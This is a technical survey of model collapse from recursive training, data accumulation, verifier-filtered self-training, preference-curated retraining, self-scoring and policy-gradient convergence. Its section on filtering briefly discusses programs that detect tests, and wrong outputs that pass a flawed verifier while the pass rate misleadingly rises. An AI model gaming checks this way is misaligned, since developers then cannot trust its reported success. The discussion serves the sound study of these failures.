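Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023 and published their main paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, in *Nature* in 2024. They trained each model on the outputs of its predecessor. According to the literature survey in Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), they found the effect in language models, variational autoencoders (a type of generative network) and mixtures of Gaussians. They distinguished early collapse, in which rare events vanish, from late collapse, in which the whole distribution narrows. They traced both to errors from finite samples, models too simple to represent the data, and imperfect learning procedures. The drift calculation covers only the error from finite samples.

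Their theoretical analysis used Gaussian data. Suppose each generation fits a mean and a variance to n samples from the previous fit. The expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each generation, just as p(1 − p) is, because the usual variance estimate measures spread around the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sample than the previous fit's mean does. The fitted mean also drifts, and its expected squared distance from the original mean approaches the original variance σ², the same as for one random real example. The final model therefore repeats a single value that is about as representative as one draw from the real data.

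Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes the variance estimate correct on average, but it doesn't prevent collapse. Each generation then multiplies the variance by a random factor whose average is one. A long product of such factors goes to zero in almost every run, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average from falling. Ott reports that the variance collapses under this kind of retraining unless the number of samples per generation grows faster than linearly. He also finds that the distance between the fitted and true distributions levels off in almost every run, so these runs would not count as collapse if the term were defined as unlimited error.

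Linear regression behaves differently. In Ott's version, users ask T random questions per round, the current model answers with added noise of variance σ², and least squares fits the next model's d parameters. The noise keeps the same variance however many rounds have passed, so the errors pile up instead of dying out. After m rounds the expected excess error is

mσ²d/(T − d − 1)

With 10 parameters and 111 questions, the regression model's expected error grows by a tenth of the noise variance every round. Its spread is fixed, so it loses accuracy rather than diversity. The Gaussian model loses diversity because it re-estimates its spread.

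### Keeping the old data

In all of these examples, each new training set replaces the old one. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the error stays bounded if developers accumulate data instead. Ott proved the same for regression with fresh questions in every round, and showed that the parameters almost surely converge.

The two-answer example shows why. Suppose that people give the right answer to the prompt 20% of the time, and that the first model learns from 100 of their answers. Its squared error is 0.16/100 on average, or a typical error of 0.04. Each later round adds 100 answers from the current model to the pool and refits on everything. When the pool contains t batches, the newest makes up 1/t of it, so that batch's sampling noise adds at most 1/t² times the initial squared error. The total therefore never exceeds

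1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... = π²/6

or about 1.64 times the initial squared error. Under replacement, every batch enters with full weight and the noise keeps adding up until the model is certain.

This works only if the pool keeps its oldest data. In simulations by Seddik and colleagues, training on outputs from only the most recent few models delayed collapse but did not prevent it. When they drew each training set at random from all generations, including the real data, one of 100 runs collapsed within 500 generations, even though each training set contained only ten samples.

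A cheaper option is to keep the N original real examples and add n outputs from the latest model each time. Seddik and colleagues derive a bound suggesting that n should be exponentially smaller than N if the model is to stay close to its first version. That condition is sufficient, but for squared error it is far stricter than necessary. In the table model, if v/N is the first model's squared error, the later rounds add at most

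v/(2N + N²/n)

This is less than half of the initial error however large n is.

Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied mixtures of real and synthetic data for a much wider class of generative models. According to *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026), this work shows that retraining is stable if the first model is close enough to the real distribution and the share of real data is large enough. The guarantee is local, so it doesn't cover a poor first model.

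### Fresh real data

Old data preserve what the first model could have learned, but learning more requires new real data. Web scrapes contain some, mixed with model outputs that nobody has labelled. Turgeman and Tirer analyse this case for Gaussians, with a pool that keeps everything and a fit that treats all examples alike. Let rₜ be the expected share of real data in batch t, and wₜ the batch's share of the pool once it has been added. The fitted distribution converges to the true one if and only if

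r₁w₁ + r₂w₂ + r₃w₃ + ... = ∞

With batches of equal size, wₜ is roughly proportional to 1/t. Any constant share of real data then satisfies the criterion, as does a share that falls like 1/ln t, but a share that falls like 1/√t does not. If all new data are synthetic, the expected squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its initial value.

The criterion describes the limit, and getting close to it can take a very large amount of data. If more than half of each batch is real, the squared error of the mean falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the size of the pool, just as with purely real data. If the real share r is below half, the error falls only like N to the power −2r. Halving the error then takes 32 times as much data at a real share of 10%, and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 1%. With 20 initial examples and batches of 10, the error at a 10% real share rises by a quarter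 before it starts to fall. Discarding the synthetic examples would help most at these low real shares. For pools of a million examples with 5% to 10% real data, a perfect detector of synthetic examples would increase the effective sample size about a thousandfold.

Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Image quality rose above its initial level whenever the batches contained some real images, but never without them. When a large share of the images was synthetic, the improvement eventually stopped, which the Gaussian theory does not predict.

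Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, analyse fresh real data under replacement, using the table model. If round t has nₜ samples, of which an expected share rₜ is real, the expected squared error follows

Rₜ = (n₀/nₜ)R₀ + (1 − 1/nₜ)(1 − rₜ)²Rₜ₋₁

The first term is new sampling noise, and the second is error inherited from the previous model. With 100 samples per round and a real share of 10%, the error levels off at about five times R₀. The error goes to zero if the samples per round grow without limit and the real share stays above some positive level. It also goes to zero with a shrinking real share if the shares rₜ sum to infinity and the reciprocals 1/nₜ have a finite sum. Hardt found the same condition on the shares for unlimited data.

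Replacing the data each round can work better than accumulating it. If the share of real data falls like 1/√t and the samples per round grow like t², replacement recovers the true distribution, but accumulation does not, because old synthetic data dilute the new real data. With a fixed number of samples and no new real data, accumulation is much safer.

For the two-answer example, these formulas give the following long-run errors in the success rate. The first model's typical error is 0.04, and each round adds or uses 100 answers unless stated otherwise.

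| Training set in each round | Typical long-run error |
|---|---|
| Latest model's answers only | 0.40 |
| Latest model's answers with 10% fresh real ones | 0.09 |
| Latest model's answers only, twice as many each round | at most 0.057 |
| All answers so far, with no fresh real ones | at most 0.051 |
| The original 100 real answers and 100 from the latest model | about 0.046 |
| All answers so far, with a fixed share of fresh real ones | 0 |

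The third row matters for developers who generate their own data, because they can reduce drift by sampling more, though this cannot bring the error below the first model's.

### Why resampling adds no information

Bakshi and Chakraborty prove a more general limit on what a single round can achieve. Let D₀ be the original data and D₁ a new dataset generated from D₀ by a known procedure that uses no further information about the true distribution. If the loss is convex in the parameters, then for any estimator based on D₁, some estimator based on D₀ alone has an expected loss at least as low on the true distribution.

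The proof constructs that estimator by averaging θ̂₁ over all the datasets D₁ that the procedure could have generated from D₀:

θ̂₀ = E[θ̂₁ | D₀]

Because the loss is convex, the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses. Averaging removes the noise from sampling D₁. The argument still holds when D₀ is added back to D₁, so the limit also applies to accumulation.

The theorem compares θ̂₁ with the best use of D₀. A developer's training method may fall short of that, in which case training the model on its own outputs could still improve it. The convexity assumption also fails for the weights of a neural network. Averaging the predictions of many retrained networks instead of their weights avoids this problem, but the result may no longer be a single network of the original size.

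Any improvement beyond the best use of D₀ must therefore come from new information, such as fresh real data or a check that rejects some of the outputs. Bakshi and Chakraborty's converse result, which assumes unlimited samples, is that refitting by maximum likelihood to a mixture with any positive share of real data never raises the expected loss.

### What changes inside the model

Much of the theory describes a model by its output distribution. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead examined the internal activations of two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained each for five generations on text sampled from its own previous version, using about five million tokens per generation. To separate the effects of synthetic text from those of continued training, they trained a second copy of each model in the same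 way on fresh samples from a standard corpus of human-written and other existing text.

Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 23 to about 30 on held-out real text even for the control copy of Pythia, which trained on real data. Comparing the self-trained copy with the original model would therefore have overstated the effect of synthetic text. By the fifth generation, the self-trained Pythia had 2.13 times the perplexity of its control, and the self-trained Gemma had 1.46 times that of its own control.

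The researchers examined the activations with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often interpret the individual features. An autoencoder trained on the original model reconstructed the self-trained model's activations less and less well over the generations, compared with the control. In Gemma, the gap was small in an early layer and large in a late one. Training the autoencoder further on the new activations closed most of the gap, which suggests that the representation had moved away from the old dictionary without becoming much harder to describe.

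The features did not recover as completely. Gupte and colleagues trained simple classifiers on tasks such as identifying the language or topic of a text. For Pythia, classifiers that could use only the one, two or five most relevant features did worse than in the control even after the autoencoder had adapted, but those that could use every feature did about as well. The information was still there, but it was spread over more features. Rotating the axes, for example, can spread one coordinate's information over several while leaving the reconstruction unchanged.

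For Gemma, adapting the autoencoder largely repaired the classifiers, and tests that removed selected features gave mixed results for both models. The evidence for lasting damage to features therefore comes mainly from one layer of one small model. Each training sequence also used only one random seed, so the error bars show variation between autoencoders but not between training runs.

The control separates the effect of synthetic text from that of continued training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. Five rounds of training on the original model's text might also change the activations, since that text differs from real text too. Training a third copy on fresh samples from the original model in every round would show how much of the change came from training on the outputs of successive versions.

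The study suggests that a monitor fitted to a model's internal features before self-training may need refitting afterwards. Good reconstruction alone wouldn't show that a given feature still carries the signal it used to.

### Does collapse threaten real training?

Researchers who disagree about the danger often make different assumptions about the data. In the most alarming results, each model trains only on the previous model's outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) object that many such scenarios are unrealistic, and they count at least eight definitions of model collapse in the literature, according to Ott. Developers can keep their old corpora, and people still write new text. Bakshi and Chakraborty add that people discard poor outputs before publishing them, so a bad model may contribute less to the next corpus.

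Critics also argue that collapse is too slow to matter. With a million samples per generation, the diversity measure in the two-answer example takes about 693,000 generations to halve. That rate applies to a single context with a million samples of its own. Even then, rare outputs can vanish much sooner. An output with a probability of one in a million has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation.

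In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) accept that variance shrinks slowly but report that diversity can fall quickly. They repeatedly trained an image generator from scratch on the previous generator's images, starting with up to 32,768 real ones. Early generators produced new images, but after several rounds they could only copy their training set. The average distance from a generated image to its nearest training image fell almost exponentially, and this decline followed the training set's entropy much more closely than its variance. The main experiments replaced the data every round, but the researchers report the same transition to copying in other settings.

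Ott cites work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which a synthetic share of 0.1% can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Turgeman and Tirer's model, however, converges even when 99% of every batch is synthetic. The difference can arise from the source of the synthetic data. If a fixed share always comes from a generator with the same error, more data cannot remove that error. In Turgeman and Tirer's setting, the current model generates the synthetic data, so the data improves as the model does.

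Developers can keep old text and add new text during pretraining, so the accumulation results imply that complete collapse is unlikely there, though progress could still be very slow when most new text is synthetic. Self-training and reinforcement learning are closer to the replacement setting, because they often discard a batch of outputs after using it and can have little or no real text. However, these stages usually add a check or a score, which pushes p in a particular direction instead of leaving it to drift.

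## Training only on outputs that pass a check

Rejection sampling adds a verifier to the loop of retraining on model outputs. The verifier checks each output, and only those that pass go into the next training set. In the two-answer example, with a perfect verifier and unlimited samples, the success rate rises from 0.2 to 1 in one round instead of drifting randomly.

### The algorithm and its early forms

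The developer needs a set of prompts and a way to check outputs, and then repeats four steps:

1. Sample N outputs for each prompt from the current model.
2. Run the verifier on every output and discard the failures.
3. Fine-tune a model to raise the log-probability of the outputs that remain.
4. Use the fine-tuned model as the sampler in the next round.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this loop to written reasoning. They gave the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J a few worked examples, had it write out its reasoning and an answer for each question, and kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer. At the start, the model solved fewer than 1% of two-digit additions. After 16 rounds, it solved 89.5% of additions with up to five digits.

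In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) used a version called ReST-EM on Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. They drew 32 solutions for each competition mathematics problem and 64 for each programming problem, and kept at most ten correct ones per problem. Accuracy on new mathematics problems rose by about six percentage points. The model's own solutions also made better training data than human-written ones, even when both training sets had only one solution per question.

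"EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables. Let p_θ(x) be the probability that an output to prompt x passes. For any distribution q that gives weight only to passing outputs,

log p_θ(x) ≥ −KL(q ‖ π_θ)

with equality when q is π_θ conditioned on passing. The expectation step sets q to that conditional distribution, which is the distribution that accepted samples follow. The maximization step fits π_θ to q, which is the fine-tuning. If both steps are exact, the average of log p_θ(x) over the training prompts never falls.

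Zelikman and colleagues also relate the loop to the policy gradient, E[r ∇log π_θ]. The reward r is 0 for outputs that fail the check, so only passing outputs contribute to the gradient. The first fine-tuning step from the current model therefore follows the policy gradient, but later steps depart from it because they still use samples from the old model.

The number of solutions kept per problem affects what this first step improves. Keeping every correct solution raises the average success rate, while weighting every problem equally raises the average logarithm of the success rate, which favours hard problems. The limit of ten is a compromise between the two. With 32 samples, a problem the model solves 90% of the time supplies ten solutions instead of about 29, while one it solves 5% of the time supplies one or two.

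If the fit is exact, the new policy is the old one conditioned on passing:

π_{t+1}(y | x) = π_t(y | x) / p_t(x) if y passes, and 0 otherwise

Filtering multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor, so their relative odds do not change. Suppose a test suite passes both genuine solutions and programs that only detect the tests. If the old model wrote four genuine solutions for every program that detects the tests, the new model will too. With a finite sample, these odds drift at random, as they do in unfiltered training, so a model can lose variety among its right answers even after its success rate has reached 1.

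If the first round of training fit the passing outputs exactly, a second round with the same verifier would change nothing, because every output would already pass. In practice, more rounds can help. Singh and colleagues reached 41.9% on mathematics after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many samples. This is probably because a network shares parameters across prompts, so training on solved problems helps it solve others. The benefit can run out quickly. On the smaller set of programming problems, accuracy on new problems fell in the second round while accuracy on the training problems kept rising.

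### Verifiers that make mistakes

Suppose right answers pass with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. A share pa of all outputs is right and passes, and a share (1 − p)b is wrong and passes. Dividing one by the other gives the new odds of success:

p′/(1 − p′) = (a/b) · p/(1 − p)

Suppose the check accepts correct outputs with probability a and wrong outputs with probability b. Each round of training then multiplies the odds that an output is correct by a/b. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, a success rate of 0.2 rises to 0.43, 0.69 and 0.87 over three rounds. If the check barely separates correct outputs from wrong ones, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.45, reaching 0.9 from the same starting rate takes about 34 rounds. If b is larger than a, training makes the model worse. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.9, the success rate falls from 0.2 to 0.14, 0.10 and 0.07.

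After one round, the success rate equals the verifier's *precision*, which is the share of passing outputs that are right. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) derives the same limit for a system that, when used, keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) studies models that train on their own filtered code. It swaps one filter for another while keeping the optimizer fixed, and identifies precision as the cause of the difference in results.

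The odds keep multiplying only if the verifier's mistakes are independent from round to round, as they might be with an inconsistent human rater. A program makes the same mistake on the same output every time. If it accepts 90% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones, the first round raises the success rate from 0.2 to 0.43. After that, everything the model writes passes, so the success rate stays at 0.43.

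Both cases follow from a more general rule. Let v(y) be the probability that output y passes. After t exact rounds,

π_t(y) ∝ π₀(y) · v(y)ᵗ

Each round of training on passing outputs changes the average pass rate from E[v] to E[v²]/E[v], where v is an output's probability of passing. The new rate equals E[v] + Var(v)/E[v], so the pass rate never falls. The success rate can still fall. Suppose the right answer passes with probability 0.9 and most wrong answers with probability 0.3, but one wrong answer always passes, and the model initially gives it once in a thousand attempts. The success rate climbs to 0.99 by round 8, but the wrong answer that always passes then becomes more common, and by round 51 the success rate is below one half. Between those rounds the pass rate rises from 0.90 to 0.95, so a developer who tracked only the pass rate would think the model was still improving.

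In practice, a and b also depend on which model is being checked. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, so b rose from 0.32 to 0.83. The verifier also rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. If both error rates applied to a strong model's answers to hard problems, a would be 0.51 and b would be 0.83, so filtering would lower the success rate on those problems. However, almost all the error rates in the review come from fixed sets of outputs, so they don't directly show how a verifier performs as training changes the model.

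Most of the accepted answers to a hard problem can be wrong even when the verifier rarely errs. Suppose the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. About 91% of the accepted answers are then wrong. Drawing more samples does not change this proportion, but it makes the problem more likely to enter the training set. The chance that at least one answer is accepted is about 10% with ten samples and nearly 100% with a thousand. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes this effect in training for mathematics.

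### Filtering by human preference

Some image generators offer several versions of a picture and let the user pick one. If the chosen pictures end up in later training sets, users are acting as a filter. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse this loop. The model produces K independent outputs, and the user picks among them with probabilities proportional to e^r(y), where the reward r(y) represents the user's taste. The next model fits the chosen outputs exactly. When K is very large,

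π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · e^r(y) / E[e^r]

Retraining a model on the outputs people choose is rejection sampling in which output y passes with probability proportional to e^{r(y)}, where r(y) measures how strongly people prefer y. After t rounds, the policy is proportional to π₀(y)·e^{t·r(y)}, where π₀ is the initial policy. This policy also maximizes E[r] − (1/t)·KL(π ‖ π₀), so the retraining has the same effect as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty that weakens every round, although the developer never writes down a reward.

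A smaller K slows this process, because selection can multiply an output's probability by at most K in one round. Suppose e^r is 3 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, so a user who sees one of each picks the right one three times out of four. With two candidates per choice, the success rate rises from 0.2 to 0.28, 0.38 and 0.50 over three rounds. With very many candidates, it would rise to about 0.43, 0.69 and 0.87.

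For any K of at least 2, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the expected value of e^r rises in each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^{r*}

where r* is the highest reward within the starting model's reach. The expected value cannot exceed e^{r*}, so the variance must shrink to zero. If the starting model gives the top-reward outputs a positive probability, the loop converges to the starting model restricted to those outputs. The original variety survives only among outputs that tie for first place.

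Even slight differences in reward therefore matter in the long run. In an experiment with small photographs, Ferbach and colleagues rewarded images that a classifier could confidently assign to any one of ten classes. Classifiers are more confident about some classes than others, and the shares of the classes became increasingly unequal, although the reward was not meant to favour any class.

Adding data from a fixed reference distribution limits the drift. Let s be the share of chosen outputs in each training set, with the rest coming from π_ref, which is also the starting policy. If M_t is the largest ratio of π_t(y) to π_ref(y) over all outputs, then

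M_{t+1} ≤ (1 − s) + sK·M_t

because selection multiplies probabilities by at most K. If s is below 1/K, the ratio never exceeds (1 − s)/(1 − sK), and KL(π_t ‖ π_ref) never exceeds the logarithm of that number. Ferbach and colleagues prove this bound, and also that the expected value of e^r stays above its initial value by at least a fixed amount. In their photograph experiment, when a third of the data were chosen outputs and the rest were real, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

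This stability limits improvement when the reference data are poor. In the two-answer example with K = 2 and s = 1/3, the bound on the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69, but the actual divergence is only about 0.006 because the success rate settles at 0.25. The rate stays close to 20% because two thirds of every training set are reference answers, and only 20% of those are right.

These results assume that people's tastes stay the same. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), users' preferences gradually move towards the average features of what the model produces. Without reference data, the process can end with the model producing only one output and users preferring that output, whichever it is. If the features of the outputs all differ, an output that starts far enough ahead in both the model and the users' preferences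 takes over. In simulations with the same photographs, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds when the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes. Cats took over when the users initially preferred cats.

Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, training reaches the same endpoint from any start. In their experiments, 90% reference data was enough for both starting preferences to lead to roughly equal classes. But at the strength of preference used in those experiments, the theorem applies only if chosen outputs make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data. Even when users choose at random, it requires a share below one sixth, although any share below 1 would work.

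A fixed preference is a stable signal in Hardt's sense. When preferences follow the model, the reference data have to supply that signal instead.

### A model that scores its own outputs

Several groups have reported improvements from training in which the model scores its own outputs. This is surprising, because resampling a model's outputs adds no information. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains how such training can help through *sharpening*, which means moving probability towards the outputs that the model already scores highly.

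Suppose a model answers ten questions with two possible answers each. It gives the right answer with probability 0.6 on seven of them and 0.2 on the other three, so its average success rate is 0.48. Training it to always give its more likely answer raises the average to 0.7, without any information about which answers are right. The gain comes from the seven questions where the model already favoured the right answer but sometimes sampled the wrong one. On the other three, the success rate falls from 0.2 to 0.

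With only two possible answers, a developer could read off the more likely one. With long outputs, computing the probability of a given sequence is easy, but finding the most likely sequence is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient general method is known. The usual shortcut, greedy decoding, picks the most likely token at each step, but it can miss the most likely sequence. Suppose the first token is either A, with probability 0.6, followed by one of three equally likely endings, or B, with probability 0.4, followed by a single certain ending. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces a sequence with probability 0.2, although the sequence starting with B has probability 0.4. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most likely sequence if that sequence has a probability above one half, so training only needs to sharpen the model past that threshold.

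Their theorems use log π_base(y | x), the starting model's own log-probability, as the reward. They call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it gives the starting model's most likely output y* with probability at least 1 − δ. The cost of training is the total number of outputs that the method samples and scores. It depends on coverage, which they measure by the expected number of samples until y* first appears, averaged over prompts:

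C = E[1 / π_base(y* | x)]

The supervised version draws N outputs per prompt, keeps the most likely one, and fine-tunes on it. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction ε of prompts need more than C/ε samples on average to produce y*. For each remaining prompt, N = (C/ε)·ln(1/δ) samples include y* with probability at least 1 − δ. With C = 100 and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 2,300 samples per prompt. Fine-tuning must also generalize to new prompts, and the number of training prompts this takes grows with log|Π|, where |Π| is the number of policies the training could produce.

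The reinforcement-learning version maximizes the expected log-probability minus β·KL(π ‖ π_base). The solution is proportional to π_base raised to the power 1 + 1/β. On a two-answer question, β = 1 raises a success rate of 0.6 to 0.69 but lowers one of 0.2 to 0.06. Smaller values of β sharpen more. This version needs a *margin* γ: the most likely output must be at least 1 + γ times as likely as any other. If two outputs have almost the same probability, their rewards are almost equal, and training has to be very precise to separate them. The supervised version just keeps the more likely of the two.

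| Method | Outputs per prompt | Main conditions | Total samples, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | About C/ε | Good average coverage of y*; a model able to represent the best-of-N distribution | C·log\|Π\| / (δε²) |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 2 | A margin γ; a coverage bound C′ ≥ C for every policy in Π | C′·(log\|Π\|)³ / (γ²δ²ε²) |

Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For some classes of policies, any method that can only sample outputs and compute their probabilities needs at least about C·log|Π|/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors. The supervised version matches this bound when δ is a constant, so no such method can do much better in the worst case. Deciding how many samples to draw for each prompt based on the outputs drawn so far avoids this bound and reduces 1/ε² to 1/ε. A variant of the reinforcement-learning version that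 deliberately explores unfamiliar outputs can avoid the dependence on coverage if the class of policies has enough structure.

These guarantees concern the most likely output, which may be wrong. Huang and colleagues tested several language models and found that the most likely of 50 samples was right more often than a single random sample in every combination of model and task. Fine-tuning the small model Phi-3.5-Mini on such outputs improved its accuracy over greedy decoding by 19% in relative terms on competition mathematics, but by only 2% on school-level problems. They fine-tuned only in combinations that had already looked promising and reported the best checkpoint, so these gains are possible but may not be typical. In some other cases, drawing more samples lowered accuracy. Some models were too weak for their probabilities to be informative, and sometimes the most likely output was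 a short one that skipped the reasoning.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, study reinforcement learning with rewards of this type, such as a model's confidence or its agreement with the majority of its own answers. They argue that all such rewards sharpen the starting model, and in their experiments performance rose and then fell with every reward they tested. The timing of the fall depended much more on the starting model than on engineering choices. However, training on small datasets avoided collapse even when the initial majority answers were all wrong. The ten-question example cannot explain this, because it treats each question separately.

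### What filtering cannot supply

Filtering only rescales the probabilities of outputs the model can already produce, and with limited samples it also misses rare ones. With 32 samples per round, a problem the model solves 1% of the time has a 72% chance of yielding no right answer. Zelikman and colleagues found that the model eventually stopped solving new problems for this reason. The method also needs a capable enough starting model, and they could not get it started on arithmetic with the smaller GPT-2.

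Their remedy was to show the model the right answer to each problem it had failed, ask for reasoning that led there, and then train on that reasoning as though the model had produced it without the hint. The hint adds outside information, but it also makes it easier to pass the check without sound reasoning. When Singh and colleagues tried it, many more solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Guessing causes the same problem on questions with few options. On a yes-or-no question, half of all guesses pass, and the model then trains on whatever reasoning came before them.

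Filtering also cannot correct an error that the model and the verifier share. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) analyses a loop in which a model trains on the answers that a verifier accepts and on replacements for those it rejects. The verdicts never depend directly on the truth, so the loop removes only the errors that the verifier can detect. If both models learned the same misconception, the verifier may accept the wrong answer more often than the right one (b > a), in which case more rounds strengthen the misconception. Self-scoring is the extreme case because the model and the verifier are the same. A check with a different source of error, such as running a program or measuring a physical result, can detect mistakes that the model's own judgment would miss.

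An alternative to discarding bad outputs is to repair them. Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, analyse an ideal corrector that replaces the model's distribution π with

(π + γπ*)/(1 + γ)

where π* is the best available model and γ, unrelated to the margin above, is the strength of the correction. Because the corrector adds probability instead of multiplying it, it can introduce outputs that the model never produces. If the model always gives the wrong answer and π* always gives the right one, a correction with γ = 1 raises the success rate from 0 to 0.5 in the data for the next round.

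Gillman and colleagues prove that correction makes retraining on a mixture of real and synthetic data more stable, provided the first model is already close to the best one. The theorem applies only when there are fewer synthetic examples than real ones, even if the correction is perfect. Their experiments on generating human movement used equal numbers of both, a case the theorem doesn't cover. They corrected the generated movements with a physics simulator, which added knowledge of physics that the model's outputs lacked. With this correction, the model avoided the collapse that occurred without it.

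## Policy gradient methods: when they converge and why they stall

Policy gradient methods take a small step after each batch of outputs and then sample again from the updated model, whereas rejection sampling refits the model to a whole batch of accepted outputs. Theorists have proved that these small steps eventually find the best policy in simple settings, but also that this can take impractically long, mainly when the model rarely produces the outputs it needs to learn from.

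### The speed of learning in the two-answer example

For a single prompt with expected reward J, the policy gradient is the sampling term of the general gradient:

∇J = E[r(y) ∇log π_θ(y)]

Subtracting J from the reward doesn't change this average, and r(y) − J is called the output's *advantage*. For a language model, log π_θ(y) is a sum over tokens, so a right answer raises the probability of every token in it, including those that didn't help make it right.

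In the two-answer example, let p be a logistic function of one parameter, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The derivative of log p is then 1 − p. Only right answers earn a reward, and they occur with probability p, so the policy gradient is p(1 − p). *Gradient flow* is the limit of very small steps, in which θ changes at a rate equal to the gradient. The derivative of p with respect to θ is also p(1 − p), which gives

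dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

A low success rate p slows learning in two ways. Correct answers are rare among the samples, and the logistic curve is nearly flat at low p, so a change in θ barely changes p. As a result, p rises about 260 times faster at p = 0.2 than at p = 0.01.

Integrating the equation gives the time to get from p₀ to a success rate of one half:

1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)

For small p₀, the first term dominates. If a developer already had the right answer and trained on it directly, training would follow the gradient of log p instead of p, and the time would grow only like ln(1/p₀).

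| Starting success rate | Time to reach 0.5 by policy gradient | Time to reach 0.5 by training on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.0001 | 10,017 | 10.2 |

The equation is symmetric in p and 1 − p, so the end of training is slow too. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.99 takes as long as raising it from 0.01 to 0.5, and the remaining error shrinks only like 1/t.

### Convergence to the best policy

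With more than two outputs, or several decisions in a row, it is less obvious that following the gradient leads to the best policy. The expected reward is not concave in the parameters, so gradient ascent could in principle stop at a poor policy.

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, study this for an agent that moves between states by choosing actions. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. A reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so the agent in effect looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. The policy is *tabular*: it has a separate parameter θ(s, a) for every action a in every state s, and a softmax turns the parameters for a state into probabilities. If V is the expected total reward, then

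∂V/∂θ(s, a) = d(s) π(a | s) A(s, a)/(1 − γ)

Here d(s) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s, and A(s, a) is how much better action a is than the policy's average action in that state. The parameter for a state and action barely moves if the policy rarely reaches that state or rarely takes that action, however good the action would be.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that gradient ascent with small enough steps converges to the best policy. The theorem requires exact gradients, which average over everything the policy might do, and a nonzero chance of starting in each state. It gives no rate of convergence. The proof is difficult because a softmax policy has a gradient near zero whenever it is almost certain of its actions, even bad ones.

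The requirement about starting states is a matter of degree, which the *distribution mismatch coefficient* measures:

D = max over s of d*(s)/μ(s)

where d*(s) is the share of time that the best policy spends in state s and μ(s) is the probability that training starts there. If the best policy spends 10% of its time in a state where only 0.1% of training episodes start, D is at least 100. For a version of gradient ascent that adjusts the action probabilities directly, the guaranteed number of steps grows with D². This is because a small gradient is evidence of a good policy only when D is modest. Otherwise the gradient may be small because the policy seldom visits the states where it could improve.

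Agarwal and colleagues show that the gradient can be tiny while the policy is still far from optimal. Their example is a chain of states with a reward only at the far end. One of four actions leads towards the reward, and the policy takes it with probability below 1/4 in every state. If the chain's length H is large enough, the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4), which is below 10⁻⁷¹ for H = 600. Yet the policy falls short of the best one by about an eighth of the largest conceivable total reward. A computer could easily round such a small gradient to zero, and an estimate from samples would almost certainly be exactly zero.

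Language models do not meet the condition on starting states, because training normally starts every answer at the prompt and never in the middle. Treating each whole answer as a single action avoids the problem, because it leaves only one state per prompt. Researchers call this a bandit problem.

### How fast it converges

In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved the missing convergence rate, again for tabular policies and exact gradients. In the bandit case, the shortfall in expected reward after t steps is at most about 5/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training.

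The proof has two main parts. The length of the gradient is at least the best action's probability times the shortfall, so at least cδₜ. A step of size 2/5 raises the expected reward by at least a fifth of the gradient's squared length. Together these give

δₜ₊₁ ≤ δₜ − c²δₜ²/5

and any sequence that obeys this falls at least as fast as 5/(c²t). Mei and colleagues also prove that the shortfall eventually shrinks no faster than a constant times 1/t, so a better analysis could improve the constant but not the rate.

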